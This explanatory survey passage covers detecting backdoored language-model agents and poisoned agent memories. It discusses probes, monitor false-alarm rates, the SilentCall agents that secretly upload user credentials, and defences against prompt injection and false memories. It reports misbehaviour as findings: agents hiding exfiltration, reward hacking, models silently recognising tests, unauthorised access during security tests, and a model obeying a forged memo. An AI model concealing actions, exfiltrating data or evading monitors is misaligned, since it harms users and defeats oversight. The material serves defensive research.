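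Later probes have had more mixed results. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments generated by Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70–80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% accurate on versions of those models trained to reason at length.

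They also found many directions that carried information about deception, from 20 in a 3-billion-parameter model to nearly 100 in two larger ones. They did this by finding one direction, removing it from the activations and training another probe on what was left. A probe that relies on a single direction may therefore pick up only part of the information. An accuracy of 70–80% is good evidence that the information exists, but a monitor with that accuracy would be too inaccurate to use on live traffic.

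Probes can be tested on reward hacking, a behaviour nobody planted, in which a model gets a high score on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the developers wanted. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. This makes it more plausible that other naturally learned misbehaviour leaves a readable trace. But reward hacking happens often enough for developers to collect examples and train a probe on them. They will usually have no examples of an unknown backdoor, which is why Anthropic's generic yes-or-no questions were appealing.

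### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector runs into trouble when triggers are rare. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger, and a detector catches 99% of these prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. The chance that any given alarm is right is

P(triggered | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. Catching every triggered prompt would barely change this figure, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless prompts. The table shows the effect of lowering the false positive rate, for 10 million prompts of which 100 contain the trigger:

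| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 99 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 99 | About 100 | 50% |

For half of a detector's alarms to be right, its false positive rate has to be about as low as the rate of triggers. Even measuring a rate that low is hard. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.001%, researchers would need to run the detector on about 300,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm.

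Even with an AUROC of 99.3%, on average 0.7% of harmless prompts score higher than a randomly chosen triggered one, or about 70,000 in every 10 million.

A false positive rate of 1% can be acceptable when the problem is more common. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June 2026 to find people misusing Claude. After each response, the monitor prompts the model to report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. At a false positive rate of 1%, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If one conversation in 100 were harmful, about 44% of the alarms would be correct.

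This monitor is meant to detect harmful users, and relying on it to detect a compromised model would be risky because the backdoored model would be writing the assessment itself, with the trigger still in its context.

A second, slower check can reduce false alarms. If it also catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first check's, the two together wrongly flag only 0.01% of harmless prompts. About 9% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice, the two checks are likely to make errors on some of the same prompts, so the improvement would be smaller.

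### Checks on what an agent does

An agent with a backdoor has to act before it can do most kinds of damage. In the pre-training experiment by Hu and colleagues, whatever the trigger was, the agent had to issue a command that downloaded and ran the attacker's program. A monitor can look for such a command without knowing what prompted it. This is particularly useful when the trigger is ordinary text, because removing that text from everything the agent reads would make the agent less useful. Hu and colleagues recommend several protections of this kind:

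- Limited permissions give an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises local files, for example, may not need to send anything over the internet.
- Isolated execution runs commands in a closed environment, called a sandbox, so that a harmful command cannot reach the rest of the computer or the network.
- Approval rules let the agent run commands from a list of safe ones, and require a person to confirm risky operations.
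- Screening uses a classifier or another model to examine each action before it takes effect.

All of these have weaknesses. Isolation, for example, works only if it is set up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had no backdoor, but a mistake in another organisation's test environment had left them connected to the internet.

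People may at first read every action an agent proposes, but as Pallakonda and colleagues point out, they often switch to automatic approval after a run of good results. From then on they rely on the agent's own summary of its work.

### SilentCall and its monitor

Pallakonda and colleagues built agents for which that summary is useless. The *SilentCall* agents help with software engineering by making tool calls, which are instructions for other programs to run. Once the system date reaches a chosen year, they make the call the user wanted and another that uploads the user's credentials. They did this for at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger. Fine-tuning had also trained the agents not to mention the upload. In the main tests their replies never did, whereas the original model, shown the same call and its result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

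Their monitor ignores the replies and checks each call in two stages. A small classifier first looks only at the call and rates it safe, warning or critical, which takes about 4 milliseconds. A language model then reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The classifier alone makes many mistakes because the same call, such as uploading a file, may be what one user asked for and out of place for another.

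The researchers tested several versions on 10,007 tool calls:

| Calls sent to the judge | Judge | Malicious calls caught | Harmless calls wrongly flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Warning and critical | Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms |
| Critical only | Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Critical only | GPT-5 nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
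| Critical only | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

They recommend the third version, which uses an open model and adds about half a second to each call. Sending more calls to the judge made the results worse because the classifier had already rated every malicious call critical, so the extra calls were all harmless and gave the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. The smallest judge missed two malicious calls that the classifier had caught.

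The perfect detection rate covers only one attack, because all the malicious calls had the same content and differed only in the conversation around them. The test shows that the monitor consistently detects this attack, which the classifier had not seen in training, but not how well it would detect others. The false positive rate is better evidence because the harmless calls covered thousands of different commands.

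The published rates also imply that about a third of the calls in the test were malicious. Real traffic would contain far fewer. If one call in 100,000 were malicious, fewer than one in 1,700 alarms from the recommended version would be for a malicious call. This is a serious problem for a company reviewing alarms from all its customers, but less so for a single user. A user whose agent makes 200 calls a day would see three or four false alarms daily, each about a specific action they can allow or block, though they may get used to clicking "allow".

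Pallakonda and colleagues also tried to detect the backdoor by testing the model without its trigger:

- **Random sampling.** They gave the model ordinary requests and raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. At the highest setting, the malicious call slipped out in 2–4% of responses. A model fine-tuned only on the harmless examples never produced it in 12,000 attempts. The researchers recognised the call because they already knew what it was, so an auditor would need another way to spot it.
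- **Changes in the weights.** Fine-tuning had moved the poisoned models' weights further from the original than harmless fine-tuning did, by a factor of 2.2 in the smaller model and 1.5 in the larger. This comparison requires someone to train a harmless model with the same recipe, which the publisher of a poisoned model could misreport.
- **Safety benchmarks.** Four tests of safety and factual accuracy could not reliably separate the poisoned models from the harmless ones. They measure average behaviour, and the poisoned models behaved normally on average.

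### Harm that looks like ordinary work

The *SilentCall* upload is relatively easy to catch because the user did not ask for it. The coding sleeper agent would pass a check for unrequested actions, because it writes the program the user asked for, with a harmful flaw in a few characters of the code. A sandbox does not help much either, because the flaw does its damage later, when somebody runs the finished program somewhere else.

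Hu and colleagues consider hidden flaws of this kind particularly worrying because coding agents are now in such wide use.

Bad advice is even harder to catch. An assistant that recommends the wrong supplier takes no action for a monitor to block, and a slanted recommendation may look the same as an honest one. Someone has to check the quality of the work, for example by reviewing code or comparing the advice with independent sources. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of code changes among the safeguards on the company's internal use of models, along with sandboxing, classifiers that block actions, and automated monitoring after the event.

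Probes might help most here, because they do not depend on the harm being visible in the output. Anthropic's defection probe flagged this kind of subtle code. It is still unknown whether probes would work as well on a backdoor that Anthropic had not planted itself.

### Monitors in use at AI companies

Developers already run probes on live models, but mostly to catch harmful users. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, compares systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, neither of which is designed to detect a model that is itself misbehaving. Anthropic's probes read every layer of the model and check both the request and the response for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes read a single middle layer and check only the request, to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. In the Google DeepMind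 work, known ways of tricking a model still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method tested.

A newer type of monitor translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Unlike a probe, this method lets an auditor read the description without deciding in advance what to look for.

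Anthropic used this method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these findings by other means. Such checks are important because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require true descriptions.

Pressure to make such tools work is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic and others increasingly worry about relying on a model's outputs and written reasoning, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

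*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, leaves open whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Anthropic was similarly cautious in December 2026. Some of its production monitors already rely on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey considers these tools too unreliable, for now, to serve as the main defence.

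## How can poisoned memories be detected and kept out?

Developers can block most of the false memories that researchers have tried to plant, but no single defence has worked for every model and every kind of false entry. Filters that examine wording catch many hidden instructions but can miss plainly worded falsehoods completely. Assistants have done better in tests when they record where each memory came from and refuse to act on outside information until the user confirms it, though they then have to ask more questions.

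A developer can intervene at several points between the document that suggests a false memory and the answer it influences.

| Point | Defence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant receives a document | Scan it for hidden instructions | Measured |
| The assistant decides what to remember | Restrict what it may write | Measured |
| The system stores an entry | Record the entry's source | Measured |
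| The system retrieves entries | Rank them by source, or block access | Measured |
| The assistant is about to act | Ask the user to confirm | Measured with a simulated user |
| The entry stays in the store | Have a person or program review it | Mostly recommended practice |
| Someone discovers a false entry | Delete it and whatever came from it | A few small tests |

### Scanning documents

Pulipaka and colleagues had five open models scan documents before an assistant read them. When a scanner found hidden instructions, it had to quote the beginning and end of the passage so that a program could cut it out and keep the rest. The best scanner, Google's Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the documents that contained an attack and none of the harmless ones. Its average score for locating the attack was above 0.96, where 1 means locating every attack. The smallest scanner located fewer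 than half.

The test was fairly easy, because the attacks came from 20 fixed templates rather than the optimised attack that the researchers used on assistants. An attack also counted as located if the quoted beginning and end were roughly right, so the score does not guarantee that the attack text would be removed exactly. The researchers did not measure whether an assistant would still store the false entry afterwards. The scanner raised no false alarms, but the three test collections held only 900 documents. Even if it read a clean copy of every one, its false positive rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 in every million harmless documents.

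Other filters did worse on more varied attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four defences against prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads. They separated attacks that contain recognisable commands from attacks that look like ordinary facts or records of past work.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless examples flagged | Caught: recognisable commands | Caught: ordinary-looking content |
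|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 52% | 18% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | 29% | 11% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 68% | 28% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% | 84% | 43% |

Retraining PIGuard and CommandSans on memory attacks raised their overall detection rates by about nine percentage points each, but adapting PromptArmor, which uses a much larger language model, lowered its rate by six points.

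Some false memories contain no instruction. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested memories such as a record that a user has 15 Spotify playlists when the user actually has 20. A four-stage filter that caught 83% of prompt injections rejected none of 360 such memories. Karunanidhi argues that better filters of the same kind would not help, because the only thing wrong with the text is that it is false. A filter could check some public claims against other sources, but it would need access to the user's account to check the number of playlists.

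### Looking for an attack in the model's activations

Pulipaka and colleagues also trained probes to recognise when a model is reading a poisoned document. They used 125 clean documents and 250 poisoned versions of them, and averaged each model's activations over the user's question. The best single-layer probe for each of six open models had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99. The attack's position in the document hardly affected performance.

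These probes detect an attempted attack, whether or not it works. One of the six models, GPT-OSS-20B, never stored the false entry in a related test on 125 documents, yet its best probes had an AUROC of about 0.98. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to block memory writes for that session or warn the user, but it would not show that the assistant stored anything.

A probe trained on one model does not work directly on another, because each model represents information along different directions. The researchers first projected both models' activations onto the directions along which they varied most. The transferred probes scored 0.48–0.54, which is close to guessing. They then looked for a rotation R that brings one model's activations as close as possible to the other's:

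R* = the R that minimises ‖X_source R − X_target‖, where RᵀR = I

X_source and X_target are tables of the two models' activations, and the condition on R allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. After this alignment, transferred probes scored 0.74–0.85, compared with 0.77–0.88 for probes of the same simple type trained on the target model, so most of the signal carried over. The method needs activations from both models, so a customer of a closed model could not use it.

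None of these figures gives a false positive rate for live traffic. Two-thirds of the documents in the probe experiment were poisoned, but an ordinary user might go months without encountering a poisoned document. When poisoned documents are that rare, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 could raise mostly false alarms, as with probes for backdoors. The results also don't show how well the probes would recognise a different style of attack, or a false statement with no instruction in it.

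### Restricting what the assistant writes

Another approach is to let the assistant read the document but discourage it from saving anything the document suggests. Pulipaka and colleagues compared four versions of this:

- **Fixed instructions** in the system prompt describe outside content as untrusted and forbid memory updates based on it unless the user confirms them.
- **Optimised instructions** serve the same purpose, but a program improved the wording by testing it, showing a language model where it had failed and asking for a better version.
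- **Marking** puts labels around the document to show that it is untrusted, followed by a reminder not to save anything from it without confirmation.
- **Fixed instructions and marking** can also be used together.

The table shows the percentage of attempts in which models that write their own memories stored a false entry meant to influence what the assistant later said.

| Model | No defence | Fixed instructions | Optimised instructions | Marking | Fixed instructions and marking |
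|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 69.6 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 | 0.4 | 78.8 | 68.2 |

The same fixed instructions stopped every attack on Gemini but almost none on GPT-5.4. Marking worked well for GPT-5.5, but DeepSeek still stored more than three-quarters of the false entries. Combining the instructions with marking helped GPT-5.4 a lot and DeepSeek only a little. The pattern was similar for entries meant to cause harmful actions. With the combined defence, the rates were 15% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for DeepSeek, compared with 2.5% or less for the others. Developers therefore have to test a defence on the model that will use it.

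The optimised instructions had clearly the best result in this test, but it may overstate their advantage because the last round of optimisation used the same attack. Some defences were less effective against attacks adapted to them. With the optimised instructions, Kimi K2.6's rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% under such attacks.

An assistant that never saved anything would also score zero, so the researchers checked that legitimate requests still worked. They gave each model 70 direct requests to remember something, under both the fixed and the optimised instructions. The models used their memory tool in 839 of 840 cases, and the saved entry matched the request 95% of the time. Most mismatches came from lost detail, but it is unclear whether the defences caused any of them because the researchers did not run the same test without a defence. None of the requests came with a document, so the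 check did not cover marking or requests to remember something from a file.

A policy of saving only what the user requests can still let in poisoned memories. In Leong's (2026) *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*, a user asked an agent to find the company's compliance rules in a document store and save them. One of the documents was a forged memo with instructions for staff to copy outgoing emails to an outside address. All nine open models in the main experiment saved its contents, as the user had asked. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Leong tested separately, saved a warning about the memo in all 100 runs and later refused to follow the memo's instructions.

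Dash and colleagues recommend precise limits on what an agent may store, which they call the simplest first line of defence. Their evidence is that the more cautious of two agents stored fewer false entries. But the agents also differed in other ways, and Dash and colleagues did not test a tighter policy on the same agent.

### Recording where a memory came from

A memory's source might show whether it is genuine, even if its wording cannot. A system can label each entry as coming from the user or from an outside document. It can then show these labels to the model, or enforce rules based on them in the program that runs the model.

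*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated office assistant that pays suppliers and sends them reports. Each model worked through 60 sessions with five variations, and Motwani planted 150 false items per model. Under the enforced rules, outside information could not trigger an action until the user confirmed it, and anything the user had stated took priority. Motwani measured the effect on normal use in separate runs with no attacker, by counting how often the assistant completed a request correctly without involving the user.

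| Model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: labels shown | Attack success: rules enforced | Completed alone: no defence | Completed alone: labels shown | Completed alone: rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
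| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models but clearly inadequate for Llama. When a trusted and an untrusted entry were both available, every model that used one chose the trusted one, in all 990 cases. But when the only relevant entry was untrusted, Llama acted on it in 347 of 349 cases, while Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Gemini never did.

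Labels without enforcement often made the assistant less useful than the full defence did. Every five sessions, the system merged entries on the same subject and gave the result the lowest trust level of its parts. Something the user had said could therefore become "untrusted" and expire 20 sessions later, so the assistant had to ask for it again. The enforced version never merged trusted entries with untrusted ones. Most of the extra loss of usefulness therefore seems to come from the merging rule, which a developer could change.

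With enforcement, the remaining extra work for the user is harder to avoid. Suppliers do send new bank details by email, and the assistant needed one exchange with the user before it could rely on each genuine detail from outside. Motwani's false items were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so the zero results do not guarantee that it will always work.

Estimates of how much these defenses reduce usefulness vary widely. Motwani cites one system that blocked every attack without losing any usefulness, but also cites work by Cerruti and colleagues in which filtering memories by source cut legitimate actions from 93% to 53%.

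A source label is useful only if it survives when the assistant rewrites its notes. A summary can drop the label and turn a claim from a web page into an apparent fact about the user. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the source record outside the memory's text, where a summary cannot change it, and checking that record before any risky action. According to Motwani, the study found that several small models could still be misled when the source appeared only in the memory's text, while the separate check still worked.

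### Filtering retrieval and isolating memory

A system can also keep a false entry in its store but make it less likely to reach the model. Karunanidhi tested a memory product that ranks each entry m by adding a bonus for trust to its similarity to the user's question q:

score(m) = a × similarity(m, q) + b × trust(m)

The numbers a and b set how much each part counts. At the product's default settings, trust could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false memories gained 0.32 by being worded like the questions, so the defence had no detectable effect. This unflattering result is more credible because Karunanidhi's company makes the product.

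When most of the outside information was harmless, raising b increased accuracy on a memory benchmark from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers came from outside, the system retrieved the evidence for none of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi found no setting that could resist the attack without excluding all outside information, and suggests instead reserving a limited number of places for outside information, a design nobody has yet built or tested.

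*Forget to Improve* (2026) reports a better result with small models that run on a user's own device. Considering an entry's source cut the attack's success from about 80% to zero, although some attacks worked again when the attacker could forge the source. The system also marked down entries that read like instructions, which would not help against a false number of playlists.

Leong tested a more drastic form of isolation. In the session where the attack would take effect, the agent had no tool for reading stored memories and could see only their names. Leong compared this with five other defences, running each of the nine models 40 times per defence.

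| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Two filters on the user's message | 88.9% each |
| Two filters on retrieved documents | 88.9% each |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 77.8% |
| No access to the contents of memory | 11.1% |

The percentages are less precise than they look. Every run used the same memo and prompts, with the models' randomness switched off, so the percentages are mostly counts of models. 88.9% is eight models out of nine, and 11.1% is one. Filters on the user's message were bound to miss the attack because it was in a document. The document filters had access to it, but one was trained on only 60 examples and the other used a very small model, so their failure is weak evidence about how stronger filters would perform.

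Isolation stopped the attack in eight models but caused it in the ninth, QwQ-32B. With its memory available, this model drafted the email to the attacker but declined to send it. Without memory, it found the original memo in the document store and followed its instructions. Cutting off memory is therefore not enough if the model can still retrieve the hostile document.

Leong reports no loss of usefulness, because the agents completed every task in runs where there was no attack. But an assistant that cannot read its memories cannot use the genuine ones, so these tasks probably did not depend on them. During the attack runs, two models made up routing rules to replace the ones they could not read. The invented addresses were harmless, but a user who relied on stored instructions would have received the wrong result.

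### Asking the user before acting

Requiring confirmation leaves the decision to a person, who may know whether a new bank account is genuine. In Motwani's experiment, the program asked for confirmation about ten times per 100 tasks with Llama. It never asked with three of the other models, because those models checked with the user before trying to act.

The protection depends on how carefully the user answers. With a simulated user who never approved a false value, no attack succeeded on any model. When the user approved half of the false values, attacks succeeded 15% of the time with Llama and at most 4% with the other models. After a mistaken approval, the system stores the false value as the user's own statement and treats it as trusted from then on.

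Motwani did not study real people, but cites field studies in which the share of people who clicked through security warnings varied widely and was sometimes high.

### Reviewing and repairing a poisoned memory

A person who reads stored memories may spot an instruction to send files to a strange address, but is less likely to notice a slightly wrong preference or several entries that cause harm only in combination. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test user review, correction or deletion. Dash and colleagues recommend a monitor that compares each stored entry with what the agent is allowed to store, do and contact, but did not test one.

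Once someone has found a false entry, they need to do more than delete it. Recommendations from surveys and system designers suggest a sequence like this:

1. Find the false entry and, if possible, the document it came from.
2. Trace the summaries, other entries, stored procedures and actions that it influenced.
3. Delete or correct everything in memory that carries the false content, keeping the true information.
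4. Test the assistant again on the same subject.

Tracing matters because false content can spread to other entries. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems. In 18–40% of the later sessions that retrieved false content from an unoptimised attack, at least one retrieved item was a copy the system had made after the original entry. In a simpler case reported by Leong, one model usually saved the forged memo as two entries, one with the rule and one with the attacker's address, so deleting only the rule would have left the address behind.

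*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists other places where traces can remain, including conversation logs, search indexes and stores shared between agents. Source records make these traces easier to find. Motwani's system could remove everything a bad document had influenced, but only if the source record had survived the agent's own note-taking.

Even deleting every false memory may not restore the right answer. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had stored the wrong name for a website button in three memories, as a raw observation, a derived fact and a short final answer. Methods that only deleted the false memories did not recover the correct name. With a method that also repeated the affected steps, the agent checked the page again, found the right name and rebuilt all three memories. This is a single worked example, but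 it shows why an agent may need to replace false information as well as delete it.

Repair can also remove too much. *MemSecBench* (2026), which follows poisoned memories through to their repair, often found that harmless memories disappeared along with the false ones, according to Motwani's summary. *memorywire* (2026) reports a recovery test that accounts for this by combining three measures:

recovery = [2 × E × U / (E + U)] × R

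E is the share of false content removed, U is the share of useful memory kept, and R measures how well the false content stays out afterwards. A repair scores zero if it does nothing, because E is zero, or if it deletes all memory, because U is zero. A repair that removed 90% of the false content, kept 60% of the useful memory and had an R of 0.8 would score about 0.58.

In a test with 30 poisoned entries, a set of detectors that look for suspicious content scored only 0.036. *memorywire* concludes that source records and restoring earlier versions are more useful for recovery. None of the automatic methods that kept the rest of the store could remove a false instruction embedded in an otherwise true memory, because deleting the memory would also delete its true content. The proposed solution is to set such entries aside for a person to review.

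Retesting is more practical here than after treating a backdoor, because the poisoned entry shows which subjects to test. Someone who has removed a false supplier account can ask the assistant to prepare a payment to that supplier and check which account it uses. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends running such checks inside the working agent, because summaries, caches and stored procedures may still carry the influence of an item that has been blocked or deleted. There is no established way to prove that every trace has gone. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found no work that formally tracks a deletion through dependent entries, summaries and later actions, and describes rollback as the most neglected capability in the research it surveyed. Restoring memory also does not reverse a payment or recall an email, so someone has to deal with those separately.
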